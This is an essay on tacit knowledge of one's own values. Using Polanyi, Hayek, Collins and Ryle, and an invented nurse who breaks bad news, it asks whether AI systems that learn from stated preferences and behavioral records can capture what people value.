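# Tacit and Embodied Knowledge of One's Own Values, and What Behavioral Data Captures

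## How a person's values could be known without being stated

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Skills such as riding a bicycle or recognising a face are the usual examples. Philosophers and economists have also asked whether some of what people know about their own values is tacit. Perhaps a person can judge well what matters to her, and act on it reliably, without being able to say much about how she does it. The question now has practical importance because companies build AI systems to learn what people want from what they say and from records of what they do.

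Suppose a nurse often has to give patients bad news. She usually tells them everything at once, but sometimes she holds part of it back. Patients and colleagues trust her judgment, and colleagues ask for her when a conversation looks likely to go badly. When a student nurse asks how she decides, she can only say that it depends on the person, which is true but doesn't help the student. The student suggests a rule of telling frightened patients less, but the nurse immediately remembers a frightened man whom she was right to tell everything.

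The nurse is invented but plausible. Agnese, Daniel and Pedrosa (2022), in *Communicating bad news in the practice of nursing*, reviewed ten articles and found that nurses take part in such conversations in settings from primary care to intensive care. They say health workers develop the ability throughout their careers. One of the ten articles recommends written protocols for beginners. Another holds that no technique works for everyone and advises giving the news gradually, which our nurse usually doesn't do. So she may sometimes be wrong, even though her colleagues' trust is evidence of good judgment. The review also found that nurses get little or no training in these conversations, so she may be silent simply because nobody taught her the vocabulary.

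### The terms

A **value** is something a person cares about and treats as a standard for judging actions, including her own. The nurse values honesty with patients and sparing them needless suffering. If she misled a patient to get home on time, she would think she had done wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a **preference** as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". The nurse prefers telling this patient everything today to spreading it over two days, and that preference reflects a value. She also prefers early shifts to late ones, but only because of sleep. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for building richer models of value into AI systems and institutions, draws a similar line, separating love, responsibility and keeping promises from tastes, fads and addictions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,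 Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) claim that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. If that is right, a list of the nurse's preferences gives the results of her weighing but omits the reasons and values she weighed.

A **stated preference** is what a person says she wants or values when asked. The nurse says, "I tell people everything, they have a right to it", which is roughly true of her, with exceptions she cannot describe. A **behavioral trace** is a record of something a person did, such as a choice, a click, a movement or a message. The nurse's traces include the minutes she spent in a room, a chart entry reading "diagnosis discussed, outlook tomorrow", and a text asking the chaplain to stay nearby.

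A **revealed preference** is a preference that an observer attributes to a person because it would explain her choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the method, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she ever picks X from a set of options that contains Y. On Monday the nurse tells a man on the ward everything when she could have waited, so telling is at least as good as waiting. On Tuesday she waits with a woman whom she could have told, so waiting is at least as good as telling. Taken at face value, these choices imply that she is indifferent between telling and waiting, when she is far from indifferent. The observer can avoid this conclusion by describing the options more finely (telling a patient *like this one*), but then he must already know which differences between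 patients matter.

Statements and behavioral traces overlap, since answering a question is also a behavior. An observer can treat an answer as one more piece of behavior or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, warn against treating saying and doing as interchangeable evidence, because they require different sacrifices. For example, it is much easier to say that one wants to save more money than to save it.

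An **idealized preference** is what a person would want if she were better informed and had reflected more, or better. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, she would have deliberated thoroughly with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors. For the nurse, this might be how she would want to handle these conversations if she knew how each earlier patient had fared in the weeks afterwards and had thought about it on a quiet day. Charts don't record this preference, and there seems to be no easy way to infer it from her present preferences and circumstances.

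Finally, a **learning system** is an AI system that builds a model of what people want from data about them. A hospital might give one the nurse's charts, her messages and a long interview, then ask it how to break the news to the next patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the standard approach, in which the system assumes that people's choices roughly maximize a numerical score, called reward or utility, and searches for the score that best explains those choices. The most common version of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, she always picks the best option. Researchers have applied the same model to actions, comparisons between two options, and sentences. Such a system treats both what the nurse says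 and what she does as noisy evidence about a single hidden score.

### Dispersed, unspoken, and about ends

Doubts about whether any outsider could hold such knowledge often go back to an argument about economic planning. Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge a planner needs exists only in incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people, so no planner ever has all of it. A planner who had all the relevant information, a given system of preferences, and complete knowledge of the available means would face only a problem of logic that mathematics could solve.

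Hayek is concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", though he concedes that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. A shipper, for example, makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone in a week, and an arbitrageur knows that a commodity costs more in one town than in the next. A planning office can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a good decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

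That leaves the man on the spot ignorant of what happens elsewhere, but prices give him the little he needs to know about it. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of users economize on it without knowing which happened.

People who borrow this argument tend to treat three claims as one, though any of them could easily be true without the others. The claims are that knowledge is dispersed, that it is unspoken, and that it concerns ends as well as means.

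Knowledge is dispersed when different people hold different pieces of it. Dispersed knowledge can be easy to state. The shipper could tell you about the half-empty steamer in one sentence if he had a reason to. Much of what the nurse knows is similar. She waited on Tuesday partly because the woman's daughter was flying in that night, and she would have said so if asked. Communication can bring such knowledge together, and a system that can converse with millions of people is better placed to do this than a planning board was in 1945. How far that weakens Hayek's case against planning is a separate dispute.

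Tacit knowledge need not be private. Millions of native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong but cannot state the rule. In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman (2021) first distinguish tacit knowledge from local knowledge. Their example of tacit knowledge is a manager's loose sense of how fast she could raise production and how that would affect morale, which she could convey only in the vaguest terms. Later in the article, they blur the distinction. A dieter who allows herself dessert at weekends may look as if she is breaking her plan when she is keeping it, and Rizzo and Whitman take this to show that self-control often involves tacit knowledge. But the dieter could easily state her rule, so her knowledge is not tacit, only hidden from someone who just watches her.

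Hayek's 1945 essay gives little support to the claim about unspoken knowledge. Oguz (2010), in *Hayek on tacit knowledge*, finds that Hayek wrote about skills and techniques of thought in the 1930s and adopted Michael Polanyi's concept of "tacit knowledge" only in the 1960s. The closest passage in the 1945 essay draws on the philosopher Alfred Whitehead and describes operations that people perform without thinking and rules they follow without understanding their meaning.

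Hayek's examples of steamers and tin concern means. He also says that people use what they know "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know", but he does little with the phrase. Rizzo and Whitman build on the same thought. They argue against policies that nudge or tax people toward what they would choose with complete information and no weakness of will, because policymakers have no access to those preferences. They cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who asked consumers to value things they had bought for themselves and similar things they had received as gifts. Consumers got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from their own purchases. Partners chose gifts about as well as consumers chose for themselves, and possibly grandparents did too, but other relatives and friends did worse. People may overrate their own choices. Even at face value, the result supports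 only the claim that knowledge of ends is dispersed, not that it is tacit, since most of the recipients could have said what they wanted.

Unspoken knowledge can also concern plain fact. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* (Archer, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) synthesizes 24 studies of how nurses notice that a patient is getting worse. Intuition was one of six main themes, and experienced nurses describe sensing trouble while the vital signs still look normal. These are nurses' perceptions of their own skill, so they don't show how often the hunch is right, but the patient's next few hours will show whether a particular hunch was. The nurse with the bad news also has to settle how much honesty and how much mercy she owes this person this afternoon. Her case seems to combine all three features, and only the combination creates a problem for a system that can ask her anything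 and watch everything she does.

### What alignment researchers have meant by values

"Value alignment" research aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether this literature has a view on what values are. They began with four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 after excluding those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as measurable.

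Of the 94 papers, 79 percent neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Yet 90 percent treat values as measurable, and 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for them, while 9 percent start from principles. Some form of utility maximization appears in 87 percent, and 91 percent do not name a particular group whose values they mean. One of the four starting papers was more explicit than most, describing its procedure as aligning the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labelers and researchers.

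The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their score after correcting for chance agreement was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did better at distinguishing preferences from principles (86 percent, and 0.47 after correction). The sample also leans toward preferences, because papers that cite the founding work on learning from human feedback tend to be about them. Still, the broad picture won't surprise anyone who has read much of this literature.

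The annotators had to classify each paper as treating values either as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles, or mark it "not applicable". Neither category fits the view that part of what the nurse values lies in how she reads a patient and responds. Smart and colleagues criticize the field and argue for a more situated view of values, but their classification still covers only what people choose and what they profess.

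### The argument

The suspicion that such a view leaves something out can be put as an argument.

1. Part of a person's values consists in skills, habits and situated responses.
2. The person cannot fully state that part.
3. Behavioral traces do not fully determine it.
4. A learning system has only statements and traces.
5. So its model omits part of the person's values.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Whether values consist partly in skills and habits (premise 1) is mostly a philosophical question. No measurement will settle whether the nurse's way of reading a patient is part of her caring about honesty and suffering or merely serves it, as a reliable car serves a doctor who believes in house calls. A good account of skill and habit would help, as would facts about how she regards her own lapses. If she leaves a badly judged conversation thinking only that she was clumsy,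 that suggests her skill merely serves the value. If she thinks she has wronged the patient, the skill looks more like part of the value.

Premise 2, about what she can state, is largely a question for psychology. The most informative experiments are those in which researchers arrange what moves a person and can then compare it with her explanation. Because the premise is about what she "cannot" state, a nurse who has never tried to explain herself, or never had the training, is not evidence for it. If an interviewer could, with patience, draw out of her a set of rules that matched her next fifty conversations, the premise would be false of her. Polanyi offers a reason to expect the interviewer to fail, since on his account people rely on some things in a way that keeps them from identifying them.

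The claim about traces (premise 3) is partly mathematical. If two people with different values could leave exactly the same records, no number of records would be enough to tell them apart, and one can try to prove when that happens. The claim is also partly empirical, because it depends on what the records contain. A chart shows that the nurse waited but doesn't show the patient's face. A video would show the face, so the premise may hold for charts but not for video.

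Premise 4 requires a list of what learning systems take in. Statements and traces seem to cover everything the nurse herself can provide, but a system also has assumptions built in by its designers and, usually, a great deal learned from other people's writing, some of it by nurses. The useful evidence here is how well systems that learn from examples of people's judgments predict new ones.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because premises 2 and 3 treat statements and traces separately, and each might settle what the other leaves open. Suppose the nurse's charts are equally consistent with her going easy on the frightened and with her waiting until family have arrived. A single remark about the frightened man would rule out the first explanation, though it falls far short of a full statement of what guides her. The conclusion therefore requires that statements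 and traces *together* leave something open, and that nothing else the system brings with it fills the gap. The conclusion also doesn't specify how much is missing, which could be most of what makes the nurse good at this or a few odd cases a year.

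## Polanyi's tacit knowing and why some knowledge stays unspoken

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) would not have expected the nurse to give the interviewer a full set of rules. Polanyi was a chemist who left central Europe to escape Nazism and later turned to philosophy in Britain. He thought that people know a great deal they cannot tell, and he attributed this to how attention works. If he is right, shyness or a small vocabulary do not fully explain the nurse's trouble.

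### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with skills. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or a completely mistaken idea, of how she keeps her balance. Riding consists of small movements that she makes every time she gets on, so Polanyi argues that if she knows how to ride, she must also know how to make those movements, though she can't tell anyone what they are.

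He explains this with two kinds of awareness. **Focal awareness** is awareness of what a person is attending to. **Subsidiary awareness** is awareness of what she relies on to attend to something else. The cyclist attends to getting down the road and relies on what her muscles and inner ear are doing. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) describes this as attending *from* one thing *to* another and calls the act that joins the two **integration**.

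If you look at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and move the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it approaches your eye. Without the paper, the finger seems to stay the same size because you integrate many clues that you aren't looking at into the sight of one finger. The paper makes this integration fail by hiding the clues at the edge of your visual field, which you could otherwise look at directly. You can't experience other clues at all, such as the contraction of your eye muscles.

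Recognizing a face works the same way. We can pick out a friend among a million people, but we usually can't say how, and any description we give would fit many strangers. Polanyi mentions that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and that even a genuine photograph may not be enough to identify someone. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only when he saw a film of him walking. The film contained clues the photographs lacked, and Fuchs could use them whether or not he could have named them.

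People can't simply turn their attention to the clues and report them because, according to Polanyi, they can't rely on something and attend to it at the same time. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. If you say the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, it loses its meaning. The clues don't have to be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of every part of his body, but he couldn't explain the principles that keep him upright.

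This is a convincing explanation of the nurse's silence at the bedside. If she asked herself in the middle of a sentence what she was noticing in the patient's face, she would probably stop noticing it. It is a less convincing explanation of why she can't tell the student afterwards, when the question can no longer interrupt her noticing. Polanyi allows that studies of people's movements can identify parts of a skill and help in training, and that taking a familiar appearance apart can deepen our grasp of it, provided we put it together again. He replies that a clue looks different once we isolate it, and that no such analysis is ever complete. Both points seem true, but they imply only that an interview will leave something out, not that it will fail.

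Polanyi's best-known example is a blind person's stick. At first the person feels the stick jerk against the palm, but with practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip touching the kerb. Polanyi calls this **indwelling**, by which he means relying on a thing as we rely on our own bodies. He thinks we come to dwell in tools, language and the culture we grew up in. He also thinks we understand other people by dwelling in what they do, as chess players come to understand a master's thinking by replaying the master's games.

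This makes him suspicious of anyone who hopes to study a mind by listing pieces of behavior. In Polanyi's view, observers can pick out the pieces only because they already understand the whole. He complains that Pavlov's experiments treat eating and expecting to eat as the same thing because a dog salivates at both. The nurse's chart supports him up to a point. "Diagnosis discussed, outlook tomorrow" is a colleague's interpretation of twenty minutes of talk and silence, and a different colleague might have written "patient not ready". But Polanyi goes further and denies that a computer could reproduce thought from explicitly identifiable steps, or that we should credit a machine with thought and feeling however well it imitated them. A system without thought or feeling could still correctly predict what the nurse would do next.

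### The shock syllables

Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary as support. As he described it, they briefly showed a person several nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after some of them. The person soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned could not identify which syllables they were. Lazarus and McCleary called this "subception". In Polanyi's terms, the person attends from the syllable to the coming shock, and so can describe the shock but not the syllable.

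Polanyi also cites Ralph Hefferline and his collaborators, who found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a million times. In another study, some participants worked out how to avoid the shocks and did so on purpose, while others avoided them without knowing how, and the two groups behaved differently. So one participant may be unable to state something that another has worked out and could explain.

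The psychologist Charles Eriksen challenged the Lazarus and McCleary result in 1956, Lazarus defended it the same year, and Eriksen surveyed the whole field in 1960. Polanyi overstated the survey's findings when he said that it confirmed subception and ended the controversy. Eriksen accepted that people's bodies could respond to shock syllables that they misnamed, but not that they were perceiving something they could not report in any way. A person who names the wrong syllable may have seen a letter or two of the right one, which could be enough to make him sweat, but a single guess gives him no way to report those letters. Eriksen found no convincing case in which people distinguished stimuli by some other response but could not have done so with a suitable verbal report.

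Psychologists still disagree about how much people learn without awareness, largely because they disagree about whether the questions put to participants were good enough to bring out what they knew. It would therefore be unwise to rely much on the shock-syllable evidence today. Polanyi says he would not have relied on it so heavily without the richer evidence from perception, so his theory can stand without it. The dispute matters here mainly for the nurse's interviewer, because "how do you decide?" is hard to answer well, and a bad answer doesn't show that the nurse has nothing more to tell.

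### The bicycle rule

Polanyi also gives a rule for staying on a bicycle. Suppose a bicycle moving at speed *v* begins to tip to the left and leans at a small angle *a* from the vertical. The rider can stop the fall by steering left. In a curve of radius *r* she feels an outward push proportional to *v*²/*r*, while gravity pulls the bicycle further over with a strength roughly proportional to *a*. The two cancel when *v*²/*r* = *ga*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and the angle is in radians. Rearranging gives

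*r* = *v*² / (*ga*).

Polanyi leaves out the constant and says that the radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. At 5 meters per second with a lean of five degrees, the rider needs a curve with a radius of about 29 meters. Doubling the lean halves the required radius, and doubling the speed quadruples it. This curve only stops the lean from growing, so the rider has to turn more sharply to come upright.

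A learner who memorizes this formula will fall off. She can't measure the angle or the speed, she has very little time to do the division, and she can set the radius only by moving her arms and hips, which don't appear in the formula. Polanyi compares her to someone wearing spectacles that swap left and right. The wearer knows he has to swap them back, yet he is helpless for days before he learns to see with the spectacles on, and he never finds out how he learned.

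People who call knowledge unspoken may mean that *this person cannot say it*, that *nobody has said it*, or that *nobody could say it*. Only the first is now true of the rule for balancing a bicycle, which almost no cyclist can state. The second was true until somebody worked out the mechanics, but the rule is now in print, and the third was never true. The rule is still useless to a learner, because a person can know the words without gaining the ability.

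The nurse's answer to the student shows at most that she can't say what guides her. Someone who had studied hundreds of her conversations might write down a rule that she wouldn't recognize and that no student could use. That rule might still be good enough for a learning system, which doesn't have to learn the way a child learns to ride a bicycle. Similarly, an engineer can use the mechanics of balance to build a machine that stays upright.

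Polanyi holds that some knowledge can never be put into words. He writes that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge", because someone has to understand and apply any explicit statement. A person who memorizes a driving manual still has to learn how its sentences apply to the pedals. *Practical Reasoning as Personal Knowing*, an essay on what Polanyi's work offers to ethics, presents his argument as a regress. If we needed a rule for applying each rule, we would need another for applying that one, and so on without end.

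The regress is real, but it proves less than people sometimes want it to. It applies to long division as much as to mercy, so it can't show that values are especially hard to state. It also doesn't show how much of a skill a written account could cover before someone has to use judgment. Such an account could cover almost all of what the nurse needs for the next fifty conversations, or very little.

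### Moral teaching that has sunk in

The examples so far concern bodies and perception, and Polanyi extended the idea to morals only briefly. Jha (2003) reports in *Tacit Knowing, Moral Development and Pluralism* that, in *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi describes taking in a moral teaching as coming to attend from it when we act. We then use the teaching as the blind person uses the stick, attending from it to something else.

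A senior colleague might once have told the nurse never to deceive a patient. At first she would have checked her sentences against the instruction. Twenty years later, she hears a doctor tell a dying man "let's wait and see", and it sounds to her like a lie. The instruction still shapes how she hears the remark, though she no longer consults it.

This tacit knowledge began as words, so at least part of it can be put back into words. The nurse could easily say "we don't deceive patients here". She would find it harder to say which remarks will strike her as deceptive, and most of her judgment consists of recognizing them. Jha adds that we are forced to notice what we rely on when something goes wrong, as when an old teaching no longer fits a new situation. If so, the interviewer would learn more by asking the nurse about conversations that still bother her than about her general approach.

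Jha calls Polanyi's ethics underdeveloped, and *Practical Reasoning as Personal Knowing* makes a similar criticism. In *From Science to Morality*, the philosopher Charles Lowney tries to fill this gap by treating moral knowledge as a skilled practice, similar to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

In Lowney's account, a moral beginner is like an apprentice who follows rules more or less blindly and often misreads them because he lacks the experience to understand them. Through practice and correction, he starts to see what the rules were for. He also learns to feel the right things, such as the right amount of fear, which courage requires. Lowney thinks that an expert no longer uses the rules as a guide at all. They are the best available summary of how she lives, and she may break one when the situation calls for it. For example, "Never desert from a battle" is a good rule of courage, but a soldier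 may have reason to break it if he finds himself on the wrong side of an unjust war.

Lowney also describes how moral rules arise. Someone sees a killing and is horrified. Later he learns that it was a legal execution, and this troubles him, perhaps for years. He may eventually settle on "a life for a life" or "all life is sacred", and that maxim then changes how he sees later killings and what he feels about them. He may go on to compare several such maxims and arrive at a principle for weighing them. On this account, a person's stated principles come late and leave a good deal out, though they shape how he perceives things afterwards. A learning system that learned only the principles would have a summary written by someone who, as Lowney admits, may be wrong about how he knows what he knows.

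This fits the nurse rather well, since she knows her rule and sometimes departs from it. But the comparison with crafts is weaker when we have to decide who the experts are. If a shipwright breaks the rules, we can see whether the ship floats. Lowney follows Aristotle in making the person of practical wisdom the final judge of right action, so we would need some other way to tell that person from someone who is merely confident. The philosopher Karl Popper thought Polanyi's views led to relativism and irrationalism. Polanyi and Lowney both reply that moral claims can be right or wrong about something real. That may be true, but it doesn't help us choose between two experienced nurses who disagree.

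Polanyi never claims that tacit judgment is inherently reliable. He discusses a skewed room, built by the psychologist Adelbert Ames, that looks normal from one spot. A boy in one corner appears taller than a man in the other. Viewers rely on their experience of ordinary rooms, and it misleads them. A nurse who has spent twenty years with one sort of patient could misread another sort just as easily. An accurate model of her judgment would reproduce that mistake, even though it did not come from her values.

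Moral convictions may also go unspoken merely because people have never tried to explain them. In *Practical Reasoning as Personal Knowing*, an ethics teacher reports often being surprised by how hard many students found it to state their moral convictions. The students were also reluctant to give advice, usually saying that everyone has to make their own decision. The essay takes this as a sign that they were tacitly aware that moral decisions are personal. It seems at least as likely that the students had seldom had to defend a moral view aloud, or didn't want to criticize one another in front of a teacher.

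### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins first heard of tacit knowledge when a referee told him that his paper on how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser was about it. Nearly forty years later, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays unspoken. In 2011, the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* published reviews by Lowney and the physician Stephen Henry, along with Collins's reply.

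**Relational** tacit knowledge can be put into words, but it stays unspoken because someone may be keeping a secret or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders learned by visiting one another was relational. Any single piece of it becomes explicit once somebody asks the right question, though nobody could ask for all of it at once.

**Somatic** tacit knowledge is unspoken because of how human bodies work. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Collins thinks people can make this knowledge explicit in principle, either by explaining it scientifically or by building a machine that does the same job. He argues that we mistake a fact about our bodies for a fact about knowledge. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where gravity is weak and a bicycle would tip over slowly enough that a rider might have time to use the formula for balancing.

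Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgments that vary with context, such as knowing when it is all right to laugh at a joke. Collins thinks we have no idea how to write this knowledge down and cannot foresee how we would, though he allows that some genius may explain the social world tomorrow.

Polanyi does not sort tacit knowing in this way, but he does draw some distinctions within it. He names two main types, practical and intellectual, and says that they are always combined to some extent. He also says that a twitch too faint to feel is unspecifiable in a stronger sense than a skier's movements. But he insists that the act of integration has the same structure everywhere, from seeing a finger to making a scientific discovery, and he suspects that all its forms are variants of one process in living things.

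Polanyi wanted to understand the act of knowing, while Collins wants to find out which knowledge can pass from one person or machine to another. Henry calls the approaches complementary, and notes that a doctor at work can't tell Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge apart because they all feel the same to her. Collins's division is more useful for deciding what a learning system could recover. If all tacit knowing has the same structure, that doesn't help us choose between giving people a questionnaire and filming what they do.

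Collins blames Polanyi for much of the confusion about tacit knowledge, accusing him of making ordinary abilities sound mysterious. Lowney replies that Collins has made them too mechanical. Collins compares skill to copy typing, and even to a sieve that sorts stones by size, to show how little mystery it involves. Lowney asks what would have happened if Collins had started with a jazz musician. It is hard to say whether her next chord comes from her hands or her musical culture, and harder still to separate the two. A fighter may likewise respond in a new and fitting way to a blow he has never seen before.

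Collins replies that he never meant to give each activity a single label, because the three kinds of tacit knowledge nearly always occur together. A fighter could defeat his opponent by hitting him with a baseball bat, but it takes collective knowledge to see that this wouldn't count as a win. In his book, Collins similarly argues that a machine can take over much of what a master baker does but can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

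Collins and Lowney also disagree about the bicycle. Collins finds it ironic that Polanyi uses cycling as a model of what we cannot tell, then prints the formula a few pages later. Lowney sees no contradiction, because the formula captures the rider's knowledge only indirectly. The lean a rider feels and corrects does not play the same part for her as the symbol *a* does for a physicist. Lowney seems right about the rider's experience, but an indirect description is enough for someone who wants to predict the bicycle's path.

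### What the nurse knows, and where a record could find it

Some of the knowledge that guides the nurse is relational, such as knowing about the daughter's flight on Tuesday. She may also always look for a second chair before she starts to speak, but never have thought to mention it. An interview can bring out this kind of knowledge, especially if something jogs her memory. Henry and his colleagues recorded doctors and patients on video during routine visits and then interviewed them about the recordings. Most of the comments were about things people had merely failed to notice at the time, and several patients recognized features of their own way of talking for the first time. The method favors that result, since a study that collects comments will mostly find knowledge that people can comment on. Even so, the nurse could probably tell us much more while watching a recording than she told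 the student.

She slows down before the worst word, drops her pitch, and pauses for a length of time she has never measured. In Henry's study, a few doctors said they adjusted their tone to the topic and the patient, but patients rarely mentioned tone, although other studies have linked it to patient satisfaction. Henry suggests that knowledge of tone may be somatic, because people who are busy talking and remembering symptoms can't also listen for pitch. Charts and interviews will mostly miss how she uses her voice. An audio recording would capture the pitch and the pauses, and video would add the patient's face, which is presumably what she is responding to. If she also relies on a cold hand or a change in the patient's breathing, other instruments would be needed to record it. These obstacles are practical, and a hospital could overcome them if patients agreed to be recorded.

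Then there is her sense of what counts as kind, or of when holding something back becomes lying. One patient in Henry's study liked her doctor because he was much kinder than the last one, and Henry sees this as evidence of collective knowledge about what makes a doctor kind. He thinks nobody could derive a formula for such judgments. He also thought no machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing shape and color, but image-recognition systems now learn similar tasks from labeled photographs. The lack of a formula therefore doesn't settle what a machine can learn.

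Recording only the nurse would not be enough here, because the standard she applies depends partly on other people's views. An observer would also need to know how families and colleagues in that hospital talk about good and bad conversations, including what they complain about and what they forgive, and would have to update the record as their views changed. Collins believes that collective knowledge lies largely in a group's language rather than in its practices, which is why people blind from birth can talk sensibly about color. If he is right, a large collection of what nurses and patients say to one another is a reasonable place to look for that knowledge.

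Most of what makes the nurse's judgment a matter of values as well as technique seems to fall under this last heading. She pauses to be kind, and she judges the pauses by her idea of kindness, which is separate from them much as the baker's sense of an acceptable loaf is separate from the kneading. But her habit of breaking the news all at once suggests that her idea of kindness isn't simply the hospital's. A record of the group would show what most nurses consider kind. To learn where she differs from them, an observer would have to go back to her own conversations, and the difference may show in only a few of them.

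## Ryle's knowing how and whether caring is a skill

What the student wanted to learn from the nurse may be an ability, which perhaps she could not pass on by answering questions. Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), a philosopher at Oxford, thought that his colleagues had either neglected such abilities or tried to reduce them to knowledge of facts. He called them **knowing how** and contrasted them with **knowing that**, the knowledge of truths. A person knows *that* Turin is in Italy, and knows *how* to cook an omelette, persuade a jury or behave at a funeral. Ryle at first thought moral goodness was also a case of knowing how. He later changed his mind, for a reason that matters to anyone who hopes to learn the nurse's values by watching her work.

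### The regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle attacks what he calls the "intellectualist legend", the view that an action is intelligent only because the person considers some rule or truth about how to act and then carries it out. On this view, the nurse would first remind herself of a principle about frightened patients, and then speak. Ryle repeated his argument against the legend in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and it goes roughly as follows.

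1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a rule about how to do it, and must consider that rule intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it well or stupidly.
3. So before she considers the first rule, she must consider another rule about how to consider rules, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of steps before acting.
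5. People do act intelligently.
6. So the first premise is false.

Ryle compares the legend to an economy in which nobody has any money and everybody plans to start with a loan.

Choosing and applying a rule raises the same problem. Suppose the student memorizes "tell frightened patients less". At the next bedside, the student has to think of the rule at the right moment, see that this patient is frightened in the way that matters, and work out what "less" means in this case. A further rule for any of these steps would also have to be applied, as Polanyi also argued. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he thinks of the wrong maxim, or thinks of the right one and can't see how to apply it. Ryle also takes a case from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premises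 of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but more premises won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the conclusion.

A defender of the legend may say that the nurse knows the rules "implicitly". Ryle calls this a shuffle. If a fool can know a rule explicitly and still misapply it, then knowing it implicitly can't explain why the nurse applies it well.

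Some readers have doubted that anyone believed the legend. In *Know How* (2011), Jason Stanley calls it manifestly absurd to suppose that people recite a proposition to themselves before every intelligent act, and he suspects Ryle of attacking a straw man. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, replies that G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing published very similar views. John Cook Wilson, whom Ryle had followed in his early years at Oxford, also came close. He wrote that a just man has a principle, though one that "lives for him only in its application in particular cases". That describes the nurse fairly well, and many people would still find it natural. Ryle would object that it explains very little, because her ability to apply the principle is what we wanted to understand.

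### Drill and training

If the nurse doesn't consult rules, we need another way to tell her skill from habit. Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces habits, from training, which produces skills. A circus seal is drilled in its tricks, and recruits are drilled in marching, until they can perform perfectly without thinking. When a recruit is trained to shoot and read maps, he learns to recognize and correct his mistakes, and so to judge his own performance.

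*The Concept of Mind* contrasts habit with skill in passages that *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) uses to defend Ryle against Stanley. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but neither is trying to get anything right. A habitual performance is a replica of earlier ones, whereas a trained person can deal with something new. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them. She also has to be able to apply them, for example to work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Bäckström and Gustafsson stress that Ryle treats thinking as part of the skilled performance, rather than as something added to a habit. A good tennis player thinks *in* adjusting her stroke, and if thinking were a separate task, she would have to stop playing to do it.

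Ryle treats a skill as a disposition, meaning a standing readiness that shows when there is occasion for it. A lump of sugar's solubility shows when it dissolves. A sailor who knows how to tie a clove-hitch can show it by tying one, but also in indefinitely many other ways, such as imagining the knot, correcting a beginner's attempt, or working out which error produced a bad knot.

The nurse's skill likewise shows in more than her bedside manner. She winces at a colleague's phrasing, guesses which family will complain, and can point to the moment when a conversation went wrong. Her charts record very little of this. A system that merely repeated her favorite sentences would be like Ryle's trained seal. A system that coped with patients unlike any she had met, and could find the mistake in a stranger's conversation, would pass most of Ryle's tests. He might still have hesitated to call it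 "intelligent", because he reserved that word for persons responsible for what they do.

### Knowing a fact in a practical way

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for decades. In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the simplest form of the view, which is that a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim.

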